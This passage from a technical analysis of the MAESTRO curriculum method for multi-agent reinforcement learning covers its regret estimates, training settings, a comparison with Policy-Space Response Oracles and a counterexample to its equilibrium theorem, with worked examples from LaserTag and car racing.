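The error δ<sub>t</sub> is positive when a step went better than expected, so that the reward *r*<sub>t</sub> plus the next prediction exceeds the previous prediction. γ is the discount factor. λ<sub>GAE</sub> controls how much later errors count and is unrelated to the λ in the minimum-probability rule. For each step, the formula sums the current and later errors with shrinking weights, then replaces a negative total with zero.

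Take a race of three steps in which the value function predicts 10, then 7, then 4 points still to come, and the student earns 5, 2 and 7. To keep the arithmetic short, set γ to 1 and λ<sub>GAE</sub> to 0.9. The errors are:

- 5 + 7 − 10 = 2
- 2 + 4 − 7 = −1
- 7 + 0 − 4 = 3

The weighted totals from each step onwards are 3.53, 1.7 and 3, all positive, so the score is their average, 2.74. Now suppose the opponent blocks the student, and the student earns 1, 4 and 1. Each error keeps its size but changes sign, so the totals are −3.53, −1.7 and −3, and the score is 0. The original version of Prioritized Level Replay ignores signs and would score both races 2.74.

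The student finished 4 points above the prediction in the first race and 4 points below it in the second, but under this estimate only the first race looks worth repeating. Mead and colleagues criticise this flaw. The estimate is based on the idea that doing better than expected shows that a higher return is possible. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is highly biased because its targets depend on the student's current policy, and they offer MaxMC to reduce this bias.

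The choice of regret estimate for LaserTag also had some direct testing, because the search over level replay settings in that game included both estimates. The search for racing did not vary the estimate. Samvelyan describes errors in estimating regret as a fundamental challenge for the approach, and says they can lead a teacher to overemphasise tasks where the student did badly by chance or to overlook informative ones.

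### Settings and cost

The main settings for the two games are:

| | LaserTag | MultiCarRacing |
|---|---|---|
| Regret estimate | MaxMC | Positive value loss |
| Replay rate *p* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Levels stored per co-player | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Minimum-probability constant λ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rank setting β | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Staleness share ρ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Policy updates in a full run | 40,000 | 4,500 |
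| Updates between frozen copies | 8,000 | 400 |
| Frozen copies by the end (approx.) | 5 | 11 |
| Training time per agent (approx.) | 7 days | 15 days |

Samvelyan and colleagues list the intervals between copies under fictitious self-play, but MAESTRO presumably uses the same intervals. The population is small in both games. The AlphaStar league and the XLand populations trained many agents at once, while MAESTRO gets its opponents as a by-product of training one agent.

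Most settings came from a limited search, which kept those with the best average return on validation levels against opponents the student had not met. For MAESTRO, the search covered λ values of 0.05 and 0.1 and buffers of 500 to 1,200 levels. The baselines with Prioritized Level Replay have a single buffer of 4,000 levels in LaserTag and 8,000 in racing. By the end of a run, MAESTRO's separate buffers can hold about 5,000 and 11,000 levels in total, respectively, so it has somewhat more storage overall but much less per opponent.

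Training starts differently in racing because a car that acts at random drives too badly to be a useful opponent. The student trains by self-play for the first 400 updates, and then the first copy of it joins the population. The baselines that use past copies start the same way.

Each update uses 256 steps from each of 32 parallel simulations in LaserTag, and 125 steps from each of 32 in racing. A full run thus trains on about 330 million steps in LaserTag and 18 million in racing. At a replay rate of 0.5, the student also plays about the same number of steps on new levels without learning from them. Rutherford and colleagues likewise count twice as many environment interactions for the robust version of Prioritized Level Replay as for training that uses every episode.

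By these numbers, a new copy in LaserTag would get about 1.3 million steps on new levels before the next copy arrived, given five copies and the minimum probability. In racing, with eleven copies, it would get only about 15,000, which may be too few to fill its buffer or to find the tracks on which it is hardest to beat. If so, the student may rarely train against some of the later racing opponents, although the paper doesn't report how often it met each one.

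Every run used ten CPUs and one V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. Training ten LaserTag agents and five racing agents took about 145 GPU-days per method, or roughly 1,000 GPU-days for MAESTRO and its six baselines, not counting the searches over settings. That is a lot of computing for two small games, and it helps explain why the racing results come from only five runs per method.

### On a single fixed level

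If the environment has only one level, each buffer has at most one entry and MAESTRO chooses only the opponent. Samvelyan and colleagues note that this makes MAESTRO a variation of prioritised fictitious self-play that weights opponents by estimated regret instead of win probability.

MAESTRO's weighting and AlphaStar's hardest-first weighting rank opponents in the same order if some policy could beat every opponent every time. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, with no draws, a student that wins with probability *x* has an average return of 2*x* − 1. Its regret is therefore 2(1 − *x*), which is highest against the opponent that beats it most often. MAESTRO's weighting is more extreme because it puts nearly all the weight on that opponent.

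They disagree when an opponent is hard for everyone. Suppose the level gives the strong copy from the earlier AlphaStar example such a good starting position that even the best response beats it only 30% of the time:

| Opponent | Student wins | Best response wins | Regret | Prioritised fictitious self-play, (1 − *x*)² | MAESTRO, exact regret | MAESTRO, MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early copy | 95% | 100% | 0.1 | 0.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
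| Middle copy | 60% | 100% | **0.8** | 19.9% | 93.3% | 3.3% |
| Strong copy | 20% | 30% | 0.2 | 79.8% | 3.3% | 93.3% |

With exact regret, MAESTRO would match the student with the middle copy, against which it has the most to gain. Choosing by win rate or MaxMC would match it with the strong copy. Once the student has beaten an opponent, *R*<sub>max</sub> is 1, even if the win was a fluke, and the MaxMC score then depends only on the student's value predictions. If these are accurate and we ignore the discount, the three scores are 0.1, 0.8 and 1.6, the same order that win rates give.

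MaxMC compares an average with the best single result, while regret compares two averages. MaxMC can therefore recognise an opponent or a level that the student has never beaten, but it can't distinguish a pair on which a better policy would usually win from one on which any policy would usually lose. The same problem arises with many levels, and it weakens one of the main arguments for using regret instead of a win rate in LaserTag. The ablation still favoured MAESTRO over the version with win-rate weighting. However, that version averages the win rate over all the levels on which the student met an opponent, whereas MAESTRO uses only the highest-scoring level. This difference may explain more of the gain than the choice of regret over win rate.

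Both methods also need a rule to keep every opponent available for selection. The baseline with prioritised fictitious self-play calculates win rates over the last 128 episodes. If the student won all its early games against some copy, that copy's weight would fall to zero and the student would never play it again. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore add a small constant to every probability, which serves the same purpose as λ/*N*.

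### Policy-Space Response Oracles

The idea of training against a weighted mixture of frozen policies comes from a more general method, *Policy-Space Response Oracles* (PSRO). *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) proposed PSRO for games with any number of players. LaserTag comes from the same paper.

PSRO starts with a population of one policy per player, each acting at random, then repeats these steps. It plays the policies in the population against one another and records the average results in a payoff table. A *meta-strategy solver* uses the table to compute a mixture for each player, which is a probability for each of that player's policies. Each player then trains a new policy to do as well as possible against the others' mixtures, and the new policies join the population.

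The choice of solver determines the method. A uniform mixture gives fictitious self-play. Putting all the weight on the newest frozen policy makes each new policy a response to the previous one. A Nash equilibrium of the payoff table gives the older *double oracle* algorithm. In these terms, MAESTRO's solver puts nearly all the weight on the copy with the highest estimated regret. It also bases that weight on results from many levels, while PSRO assumes a fixed game.

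The minimum probability has a precedent here too. Lanctot and colleagues argue that responses to an exact equilibrium can fail against any policy that the equilibrium leaves out. Their solvers therefore give each of the *K* + 1 policies in a population a probability of at least γ/(*K* + 1), where γ is an exploration constant, which is λ/*N* in different notation. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes such minimums as a form of regularisation, since the new policy trains against more than the few opponents in one equilibrium. Other solvers in the survey get a similar effect by mixing the equilibrium with a uniform distribution or with earlier mixtures.

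Rock-paper-scissors shows how the aims of the two methods differ. Suppose the population contains only Rock and Paper. Paper beats Rock, so the equilibrium between them is to always play Paper, and double oracle adds the best response, Scissors. Scissors alone would be a bad final policy because it always loses to Rock. But PSRO returns a mixture over the whole population, and once Scissors is added, the equilibrium is to play each of the three a third of the time.

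MAESTRO has to train one policy that copes with every opponent it might face. If one opponent always plays Rock and another always plays Paper, the minimax-regret policy plays Paper two-thirds of the time and Scissors one-third. It earns 1/3 on average against either opponent, where the best response would earn 1, so its regret is 2/3. A student that plays Scissors too often has more regret against Rock, so MAESTRO picks Rock as its opponent more often, and likewise picks Paper more often for a student that overplays Paper. This near-greedy choice can push the student towards the right balance if MAESTRO switches opponents before the student overcorrects.

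In both methods, a population is only useful if its members differ. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) points out that small changes to a mixture often leave the best response unchanged. In rock-paper-scissors, Scissors is the best response to any mixture with enough Paper. The method therefore uses a widely spread pool of candidate mixtures to find responses that a single solver would miss. MAESTRO has no comparable step. Its opponents are snapshots of one student, taken at fixed intervals, and the algorithm does nothing to make successive snapshots play differently.

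However, MAESTRO is much simpler to run. PSRO has to fill in a payoff table with *K*<sup>*n*</sup> entries for *n* players with *K* policies each, and it may have to relearn basic skills when a new policy starts from scratch. Lanctot and colleagues address both problems with a parallel version that trains a fixed number of policies at once and updates the mixtures from ongoing games, without storing a table. MAESTRO simplifies this further by training a single student, which keeps its skills from start to finish. All the scores come from episodes the student plays anyway, so the frozen copies never have to play one another.

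MAESTRO's simpler method has no convergence guarantee, even in principle, because its theorem describes the student at an equilibrium but doesn't establish that training reaches one. Bighashdel and colleagues explain that PSRO with a Nash solver does reach an equilibrium of any finite game, given enough iterations, as long as training has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. In partially observable games, though, the number of iterations can be exponential.

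## How the two curricula affect each other during training

In MAESTRO, the choice of opponents and the choice of levels affect each other through the student. A stronger opponent changes which levels have high regret. The student learns from those levels, and a frozen copy of it later joins the population of opponents.

### Stronger opponents and smaller mazes

Samvelyan and colleagues tracked the LaserTag levels that MAESTRO gave the student. The share of wall squares rose throughout training. Grid size rose at first, then fell after more skilled opponents joined the population, and MAESTRO ended up using smaller grids than the baselines. The random generator's levels averaged a 10 × 10 grid with 25% walls throughout, so these trends come from which levels the teacher kept and replayed.

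The proposed explanation for the reversal is how often the agents meet. The first LaserTag opponent is probably an untrained policy, so the main difficulty early on is finding it, which is harder in a large maze. Against a capable opponent, a small maze with many walls is harder, because the student meets the opponent sooner and has to navigate and fight at the same time.

Two other factors may have contributed. A large random grid with many walls is more likely to cut the agents off from each other, which leaves no regret, so a preference for dense walls would favour small grids regardless of the opponent. The baselines with Prioritized Level Replay are a partial check on this explanation, because they also came to favour dense walls but shrank the grids less. MaxMC's low scores for levels without a win may also favour small grids, because a student is less likely to beat a skilled opponent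 in its first few attempts on a large maze.

The race tracks changed in a similar way. MAESTRO and the level replay baselines all came to favour tracks with enclosed areas and many notches, where the track bends inwards. MAESTRO also gradually made the winding parts less intense. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest that such tracks have more stretches where the cars can compete without losing points over the whole lap. This fits the rewards, since reaching every tile second halves a car's points. The opponent therefore matters a lot, but only to a student that can stay on the track.

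The evidence that opponents caused these shifts is mostly the timing of the shifts. A more direct test would be to stop adding copies partway through a LaserTag run. If the grids then kept growing, the new opponents would be the likely cause of the reversal in the normal runs.

### How levels shape the next opponents

The levels also influence the co-players, but more slowly. If small, dense mazes dominate replay in the 8,000 updates between two LaserTag copies, the next copy will have practised mainly close fighting in corridors. It will probably be hardest to beat in similar mazes, so its buffer will fill with them too.

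This loop can improve a skill, but it can also narrow the curriculum. Suppose the student stops practising on open ground and gets worse there. New copies of the student are then equally weak there, so they can't expose the weakness. An earlier copy still can, if it was good on open ground and the teacher draws it often enough. Samvelyan and colleagues don't report how the copies differ in style, so it's unclear whether their curriculum narrowed in this way.

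A population of the student's past selves contains only strategies the student has already used. *PopGen* (2026) shows that this range can be narrow in cooperative games. In one game, partners can meet at any of four landmarks, but each policy trained by self-play always went to just one of them. Four policies trained from different random seeds covered only 2.8 landmarks on average, and in one of five runs all four chose the western landmark. Saving earlier checkpoints of these policies didn't help, because the checkpoints behaved the same way and differed only in skill.

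Competition should produce more variety, since an opponent that learns to beat the student's strategy gives the student a reason to change it, while a partner at the western landmark does not. The poker agent *AlphaExploitem* (2026) uses this variety by training against its past versions, which supply patterns of play that its hand-written opponents lack. It also trains against those hand-written opponents, which its designers made too aggressive, too cautious or flawed in other ways. MAESTRO has no such outside source of strategies.

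Past copies also take up training time. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* attributes its slightly worse results with past copies to the student training against opponents whose mistakes it could already exploit. A second learning algorithm also did worse with past copies, winning 28.8% of games against the strongest scripted opponent, compared with 32.5% after ordinary self-play. The paper suggests that the extra diversity might help in longer training. MAESTRO limits the waste by giving an old copy only the minimum probability of being selected unless that copy's buffer contains the highest score.

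### Scores that go out of date

A regret score depends on the level, the student and the opponent. In self-play, the opponent changes with every update, so a stored score soon refers to an opponent that no longer exists. Here are invented regrets for two mazes, with the earlier student and opponent taken from update 8,000 and the later ones from update 16,000:

| | Earlier student, earlier opponent | Later student, earlier opponent | Later student, later opponent |
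|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | **0.8** | **0.3** | 0.2 |
| Winding maze | 0.4 | 0.2 | **0.9** |

Suppose a teacher using self-play and a single buffer scores both mazes at update 8,000 and doesn't replay them until update 16,000. Its stored scores are 0.8 for the open grid and 0.4 for the other maze, so it still ranks the open grid first. But the student now plays against its current self, and the true regrets are 0.2 for the open grid and 0.9 for the other maze, so the teacher prefers the maze where the student has less to gain.

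MAESTRO stores the same two scores in the buffer of the copy frozen at update 8,000. That copy has not changed, so any error in the scores comes from changes in the student. The true regrets against it are now 0.3 and 0.2, so both scores are too high, but the open grid still ranks first. The copy frozen at update 16,000 has its own buffer, which can record the winding maze's 0.9 if the maze is paired with that copy.

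However, the random generator almost never produces the same maze twice, and MAESTRO doesn't carry levels over from one buffer to another. The search for hard levels therefore starts from scratch with each new copy's buffer, although mazes that were hard against the previous copy would be good candidates.

Self-play causes another problem for MaxMC that replaying a level cannot fix. If the student once beat a much weaker version of itself on a maze, its best return there, *R*<sub>max</sub>, stays at 1 even if the current opponent is unbeatable on that maze. A frozen opponent doesn't cause this problem, because an old win against it still shows that a win is possible.

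Freezing the opponents doesn't by itself give the teacher a separate level score for each one. The baselines that combine level replay with fictitious self-play have frozen opponents but only one buffer, so a level's score comes from whichever opponent the student last met there. The teacher then uses that score for every opponent.

Rutherford and colleagues provide indirect evidence that changing co-players make it harder to choose levels by regret. They trained four robots at once to navigate a shared map and scored each level by averaging the robots' regret estimates. The existing methods for choosing levels did no better than choosing them at random. The researchers attribute this to poor value predictions, but the other robots' changing policies would also have put the stored scores out of date, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

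Scores in separate buffers still go out of date as the student changes. MAESTRO relies on the staleness term in Prioritized Level Replay to refresh them, which can be slow for an opponent at the minimum probability. With five copies in LaserTag, such an opponent gets 2% of episodes, and staleness determines which level is chosen in 30% of its replays. Replaying all 1,000 of its levels through those draws alone would take at least 1,000 / (0.02 × 0.3), or about 167,000 training episodes. If an episode lasts 100 steps, that is about 2,000 policy updates, compared with about 45 for the favoured opponent.

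Frequent replay soon corrects a top score that is too high, but a score that is too low can last much longer. If the student forgets how to play a low-ranked level, the level's score stays too low until the teacher happens to replay it.

The rule for replacing levels can also keep old scores in the buffer. When the buffer is full, the robust version of level replay by Jiang and colleagues replaces the level with the lowest replay probability, but only if the new level has a higher score. Because staleness raises the replay probability, a low-scoring level that the student hasn't played for a long time can outlast one it has just replayed.

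*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in training language models on stored attempts at a task. It lowers an attempt's priority exponentially with age, while Prioritized Level Replay makes an old level more likely to be replayed. The difference makes sense because a stored attempt is a fixed record of what an earlier model did, whereas the current student can play an old level again, which updates its score.

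### The cost of scoring pairs

Adding co-players multiplies the number of scores. Ten frozen copies with 1,000 levels each give 10,000 scores, most of them based on very few episodes. A LaserTag episode ends in 1, −1 or 0, so a single result is a poor estimate of the average return. If wins and losses are equally likely, estimating the average with a standard error of 0.2 takes 25 episodes. Doing this for all 10,000 pairs would take 250,000 episodes, or 25 million steps at 100 steps per episode. That is about 8% of a LaserTag student's training steps in a full run, and the student would change in the meantime. Using the value function's predictions avoids most of these episodes, but the scores then contain the value function's errors.

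Rutherford and colleagues keep their scores up to date by replacing them. With the default settings, their method tests the current policy on 5,000 new random levels after every 50 updates and keeps the best 1,000. Each level gets 2,000 steps, so one refresh takes 10 million steps. This is practical in their simulators, which run many copies in parallel on a graphics processor. Repeating the refresh for each of ten opponents would take 100 million steps, nearly a third of the training steps in a full LaserTag run.

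Hard pairs may also be rare and so difficult to find. Mead and colleagues studied a single-agent version of this problem, using random mazes with a key and a locked door, only a small share of which require the student to use them. Level replay performed extremely poorly with either of MAESTRO's regret estimates when the test mazes required the key.

The search is even harder in MAESTRO because it tries each new maze against only one opponent. With ten copies and λ = 0.1, a copy at the minimum probability gets 1% of the new mazes, so the teacher would miss 99% of the mazes that are hard only against that copy.

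### Better estimates and unpredictable opponents

Mead and colleagues' own estimate, maximised negative advantage, made level replay the strongest of the existing methods on the mazes with keys. It measures how far the student fell short of its most promising point in an episode. As a formula, let *G*<sub>k</sub> be the student's rewards over the first *k* steps plus the value function's prediction for the rest of the episode:

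$$G_k = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_i + \gamma^k V(s_k)$$

Over a stretch of *n* steps, the estimated regret is the highest of these totals minus the last one:

$$\max_{0 \le k \le n} G_k - G_n$$

The full score averages this quantity over stretches of different lengths and over every starting step.

The three-step race from the discussion of positive value loss shows the difference. In both races, the value function predicted 10, 7 and 4 points still to come at the three steps. The blocked student earned 1, 4 and 1. With no discount, adding the points earned so far to those predicted still to come gives totals of 10, 8, 9 and 6, so the estimated regret over the whole race is 4. The successful student earned 5, 2 and 7, which gives totals of 10, 12, 11 and 14 and an estimated regret of 0. Positive value loss instead scored the successful race higher. For a teacher choosing opponents, ranking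 the blocked race higher seems better, because the student has more to learn from an opponent that blocks it.

But the argument behind this estimate depends on the environment being deterministic, meaning that the same actions always lead to the same result, so a better policy could return to the point with the highest total. Opponents trained by reinforcement learning usually violate this condition because they choose their moves with some randomness.

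Suppose the student's predicted return is 0 until the opponent turns left or right at random, and then becomes 0.8 or −0.8 depending on the direction. If the turn is unfavourable, the regret estimate includes a shortfall of 0.8, even if no policy could have done better on average. A teacher that uses this estimate could favour unpredictable opponents over ones that would teach the student more.

*TRACED*, by Cho and colleagues, scores levels, so it would run a similar risk only if someone applied its regret estimate to pairs. The estimate relies on a model that predicts the student's next observation. In a maze with an opponent in view, that observation depends partly on the opponent's move. If the opponent moved at random, the model would make prediction errors however long it trained, and these errors could inflate the regret estimate.

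### Regret that training cannot remove

Even exact scores can lead a teacher astray if the student can't tell which level or opponent it faces. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, allow for this by accounting for the lowest regret that a single fixed policy can achieve. The same idea splits a student's average regret over a mixture of pairs into two parts:

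$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\theta}(\pi^{*},\pi')\big]-\max_{\hat\pi}\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\theta}(\hat\pi,\pi')\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}+\underbrace{\max_{\hat\pi}\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\theta}(\hat\pi,\pi')\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\theta}(\pi,\pi')\big]}_{\text{reducible}}$$

The best response π\* can differ from pair to pair, but π̂ is a single policy for the whole mixture, so training can remove only the reducible part of the regret.

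In the earlier LaserTag example, one opponent attacks from the left and the other from the right. Suppose that watching the correct side gives an average return of 0.8 and watching the wrong side gives −0.4. If both opponents are equally likely, the best response to each opponent averages 0.8, but any single policy averages 0.2, so the irreducible regret is 0.6.

MAESTRO would rarely train the student on an equal mixture of the two attackers, because it gives most episodes to one opponent at a time. While most episodes use the left attacker, the student can remove its regret against that opponent by always watching the left. Its regret against the right attacker then rises to 1.2, and the teacher switches to that attacker. The student could alternate between the two sides indefinitely, and the score of the current pair would fall each time as if the student were making progress.

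Memory would help if the student could recognise an opponent from its behaviour. The LaserTag student has a recurrent network, which can retain information during an episode, but the first hit ends the episode. The racing student receives only the last four frames.

Beukman and colleagues call the failure in their T-maze example *regret stagnation*. The minimax-regret criterion doesn't distinguish between the many policies that can achieve the lowest possible maximum regret, even if those policies differ greatly on other levels.

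Their lever game is an extreme case. The student pulls one of 64 levers, and only one is correct. If the level shows which one, the reward is 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other, so regret can't exceed 2. If the level hides the answer, the rewards are ten times as large. Guessing then earns −9.7 on average, while a policy that happened to pull the correct lever would earn 10, so the regret is 19.7. A teacher with exact regret scores almost never chooses levels that show the answer. Its student guessed as well as possible when the answer was hidden, but failed when it was visible.

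Beukman and colleagues propose a remedy that trains the student in stages. At each stage, the student must keep its behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels from earlier stages, where a situation is everything the student has seen and done so far in the episode. They prove that each stage preserves the student's regret on the earlier levels and never raises the largest regret on the remaining levels.

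The *ReMiDi* algorithm approximates this with several level buffers. It runs robust level replay on the first buffer for a fixed time, then starts another buffer and rejects levels that the student can't distinguish from earlier ones. The student learns only from the parts of an episode that couldn't have happened on the earlier levels.

ReMiDi solved every lever level with a visible answer and guessed as well as robust level replay on the others. On a mixture of walking tasks and gambles on a hidden action, four simulated robots had average walking scores of 193 to 344 with ReMiDi, compared with −50 to 126 with robust level replay. In mazes, robust level replay sampled almost only T-mazes by the end of training, while ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes and solved more of the test set.

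They designed these tasks to contain a lot of irreducible regret and gave the teacher exact regret scores. They acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because practical regret estimates are inaccurate enough to hide it. They expect stagnation to matter more as estimates improve and environments become more complex.

Extending ReMiDi to opponents would be difficult. It requires checking whether a situation could have arisen on an earlier level, which Beukman and colleagues could compute exactly in their experiments. But if two opponents both give every move a nonzero probability, anything the student sees against one in a maze could also have happened against the other. After the first opponent, ReMiDi would fix the student's behaviour for that entire maze, leaving nothing to learn from the second. A workable version would have to consider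 how likely each opponent was to produce what the student has seen. Beukman and colleagues suggest learning a model of such probabilities for levels to make their method more practical.

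## What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Samvelyan and colleagues also prove a theorem about a Nash equilibrium between the student and the teacher. They conclude that at this equilibrium, in a two-player zero-sum game, the student plays as well as it can against opponents who know the level, and these opponents play as well as they can against the student. The conclusion about the opponents doesn't follow, and a game with two moves per player is a counterexample. The equilibrium still guarantees that the student has a minimax-regret policy.

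### The theorem and its corollary

A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* extends Nash equilibrium to games in which players have private information, such as a hand of cards in poker. All players know how likely each hand is, and at equilibrium each does as well as possible on average, given their own hand and the others' policies.

In the theorem, the private information is the level θ, which is drawn from a distribution *D*. The co-player knows the level, while the student gets only its usual observations. In LaserTag, the opponent would have a map of the whole maze, and the student would see only a 5 × 5 patch. Samvelyan and colleagues call this the −*i*-knowing game, because −*i* stands for every player except the student, *i*.

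The co-player can play differently on each level, so write σ(θ) for its policy on level θ. The student's policy π and the co-player's σ form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if

$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\hat\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim D}\left[V^{\theta}(\hat\pi, \sigma(\theta))\right] \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma(\theta) \in \arg\min_{\pi'} V^{\theta}(\pi, \pi') \;\text{ for every } \theta \text{ that } D \text{ can produce}$$

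So the student has the best single policy for the whole mixture of levels, and the co-player minimises the student's return on each level, which also maximises its own return because the game is zero-sum. According to the theorem, a student at equilibrium with the teacher follows the student's policy from such a pair, and *D* is a distribution of levels that maximises regret.

The co-player's extra information comes from the teacher's choice of opponent. If the teacher can pick a specialist for each maze, the opponents as a group behave as if they knew the maze, even if none of them sees more than the student does.

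A corollary covers games in which the student sees everything, so it can recognise each level and adapt to it. The best policy for the mixture is therefore also the best on every level in it. Knowing the level no longer gives the co-player an advantage, and the two policies form an ordinary Nash equilibrium on each level that the teacher uses.

### The two halves of the proof

The proof starts from the equilibrium between student and teacher. Let *M* be the teacher's distribution over pairs of level and co-player. The student's policy maximises its average return over *M*, and *M* maximises the student's average regret:

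$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\hat\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(\theta,\pi')\sim M}\left[V^{\theta}(\hat\pi,\pi')\right], \qquad M \in \arg\max_{\hat M}\; \mathbb{E}_{(\theta,\pi')\sim \hat M}\left[V^{\theta}(\pi^{*},\pi') - V^{\theta}(\pi,\pi')\right]$$

Samvelyan and colleagues then split *M* into *D*, how often each level comes up, and σ(θ), the mix of co-players that the teacher pairs with level θ. Suppose the teacher pairs maze 1 with an attacker in 30% of episodes and with a defender in 20%, and pairs maze 2 with the attacker in the other 50%. Under *D*, each maze then comes up in half of the episodes. On maze 1, σ is the attacker 60% of the time and the defender 40%, and on maze 2 it is always the attacker.

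The student's half of the result holds because drawing a maze from *D* and then an opponent from σ produces the same episodes as drawing the pair from *M*. A policy that earns the most under *M* therefore also earns the most in the modified game.

The part of the proof about co-players holds the level fixed. The teacher can choose co-players separately for each level, so the ones it chooses must maximise the student's regret on that level. Samvelyan and colleagues infer that these co-players are also best responses to the student. But a best response to the student minimises *V*<sup>θ</sup>(π, π′), which is only the second term of regret. The first term, the return of π\*, also depends on the co-player. A co-player that makes bad mistakes raises this term, so it can produce the highest regret even if the student does well against it.

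### A counterexample with one level

Take a game with a single level and one move each. The student either plays safe or attacks, and the opponent is either guarded or careless. The table gives the student's returns, and the opponent gets the opposite:

| | Guarded opponent | Careless opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 |
| Attack | −1 | 10 |
| Best possible return | 0 | 10 |

The student's regret is 1 if it attacks a guarded opponent, 10 if it plays safe against a careless one, and 0 otherwise. If it attacks with probability *p*, its regret is *p* against the guarded opponent and 10(1 − *p*) against the careless one. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *p* = 10/11, where both regrets are 10/11.

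The student's two moves must earn the same on average under the teacher's mixture, or the student would have a reason to change. If the teacher sends the careless opponent with probability *q*, attacking earns −(1 − *q*) + 10*q* on average, and playing safe earns 0. These are equal when *q* = 1/11.

The student and the teacher are now at equilibrium, but the opponent isn't playing a best response. Against a student that attacks 91% of the time, an opponent trying to win would always be guarded and would gain 10/11 per game. But the teacher sends the careless opponent in one game out of 11, and the student earns about 9.1 on average in those games.

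In every Nash equilibrium of the original game, the student always plays safe. If it attacked with any positive probability, the opponent would always be guarded, and attacking would lose. The student's policy at equilibrium with the teacher is therefore not part of any Nash equilibrium. The game has only one level, with no hidden information about it, so the example contradicts both the theorem and the corollary.

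The gap widens if the careless opponent makes a bigger mistake. If attacking that opponent earned 100 instead of 10, the student would attack with probability 100/101, even though an opponent trying to win would still be guarded.

Samvelyan's thesis repeats the theorem, the corollary and the proof without changes, and no later paper seems to have corrected them.

### Worst-case regret and worst-case return

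The minimax-regret guarantee still holds because the best possible return on a pair doesn't depend on the student. A student that maximises its average return under *M* therefore also minimises its average regret. This means the student and the teacher are playing a zero-sum game in which the payoff is regret. Beukman and colleagues point out that at a Nash equilibrium of this game, a single agent has a minimax-regret policy. The same is true for pairs, because a frozen co-player is in effect part of the environment.

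A Nash policy in a two-player zero-sum game has a different property: it maximises the student's worst return. The two criteria give very different results in the safe/attack game:

| Student's policy | Return against guarded | Return against careless | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0 | 0 | **0** | 10 |
| Attack with probability 10/11 | −0.91 | 9.09 | −0.91 | **0.91** |

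Which policy is better depends on the student's opponents. The minimax-regret policy earns more when more than one in 11 opponents is careless, but it loses 0.91 per game against an opponent that adapts. In a competitive game, Samvelyan's argument that minimax regret gives consistent performance therefore holds when performance is measured relative to the best response, but not necessarily when it is measured by return.

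Similar gaps were already known in game theory. Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Iterated Regret Minimization*, discuss a lopsided version of matching pennies. The first player earns 320 if both players choose A, 80 if both choose B and 40 if they differ. To minimise its largest regret, this player should choose A with probability 0.875, which keeps regret to 35. To maximise its worst return, it should choose A with probability 0.125, which guarantees 75 on average, compared with 45 under the minimax-regret policy. The game is not zero-sum, and in its Nash equilibrium the first player chooses A half of the time. In experiments that Halpern and Pass cite, people in that role chose A 96% of the time.

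In *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty*, Renou and Schlag (2008) argue for regret because Nash equilibrium implicitly assumes that players know one another's strategies, which is unreasonable in a game they play only once. They object to worst-case return because it means looking only at the worst situations, even if the choice makes little difference there. In one of their examples, with the free parameter set to 100, one option earns 0, 100 or 49.5 in three possible situations, and the other earns 0.01, 1 or 50. Under worst-case return the second option is better, because its lowest payoff is higher by 0.01. Under minimax regret the first is better.

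Halpern and Pass give a competitive example in which two firms sell the same product at no cost to themselves. Customers want 100 units at any price up to $200 and buy from the cheaper firm. If prices are in whole dollars, neither firm charges more than $2 at a Nash equilibrium. A firm that picks a single price to minimise its largest regret charges $100 or $101, because a lower price would forgo too much if the rival charged $200, and a higher one would lose too many sales if the rival charged slightly less. Renou and Schlag find that maximising worst-case return also leads sellers to price at cost in such markets, and they argue that the higher prices under minimax regret are closer to what real sellers charge.

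Evidence about human sellers clarifies the choice between rewarding a student for exploiting opponents' mistakes (regret) and for being hard to exploit (worst-case return), but it doesn't show which criterion is right for training a game-playing agent.

Renou and Schlag also describe a middle course, in which a player expects the others to follow their equilibrium policies with probability 1 − ε and allows for any behaviour with probability ε. In the safe/attack game, the equilibrium opponent is guarded, so the student's largest regret is

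$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,\max\big(p,\; 10(1-p)\big)$$

This is lowest at *p* = 0 if ε is below 1/11 and at *p* = 10/11 if ε is above 1/11. A student that assigns a probability above 10/11 to facing a guarded opponent should therefore always play safe.

Another odd feature of minimax regret is that the choice between two policies can depend on a third. If the student must commit to one move, the largest regret is 1 for attacking and 10 for playing safe, so minimax regret favours attacking. If the student could also use a third move that earns 12 against a guarded opponent and −20 against a careless one, the best possible return against the guarded opponent would rise to 12. The largest regret would then be 13 for attacking and 12 for playing safe, so minimax regret would favour playing safe over attacking, although neither move's returns have changed. Playing safe has the better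 worst-case return in both cases. Renou and Schlag don't find such reversals disturbing, because experiments suggest that people's choices also depend on what else is available.

### When the theorem holds

The proof works if the best possible return on each level θ, written *b*(θ), is the same against every co-player. Regret is then *b*(θ) − *V*<sup>θ</sup>(π, π′), and only the second term changes with the co-player. The co-player with the highest regret is therefore the one against which the student gets the lowest return, as the proof requires.

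An approximate version of the theorem applies when the best possible returns on a level differ by at most *d* across co-players. The student's return against the teacher's chosen co-player is then within *d* of its lowest return against any co-player on that level. In the safe/attack game, *d* is 10, and the student earns exactly 10 more against the careless opponent than against the guarded one.

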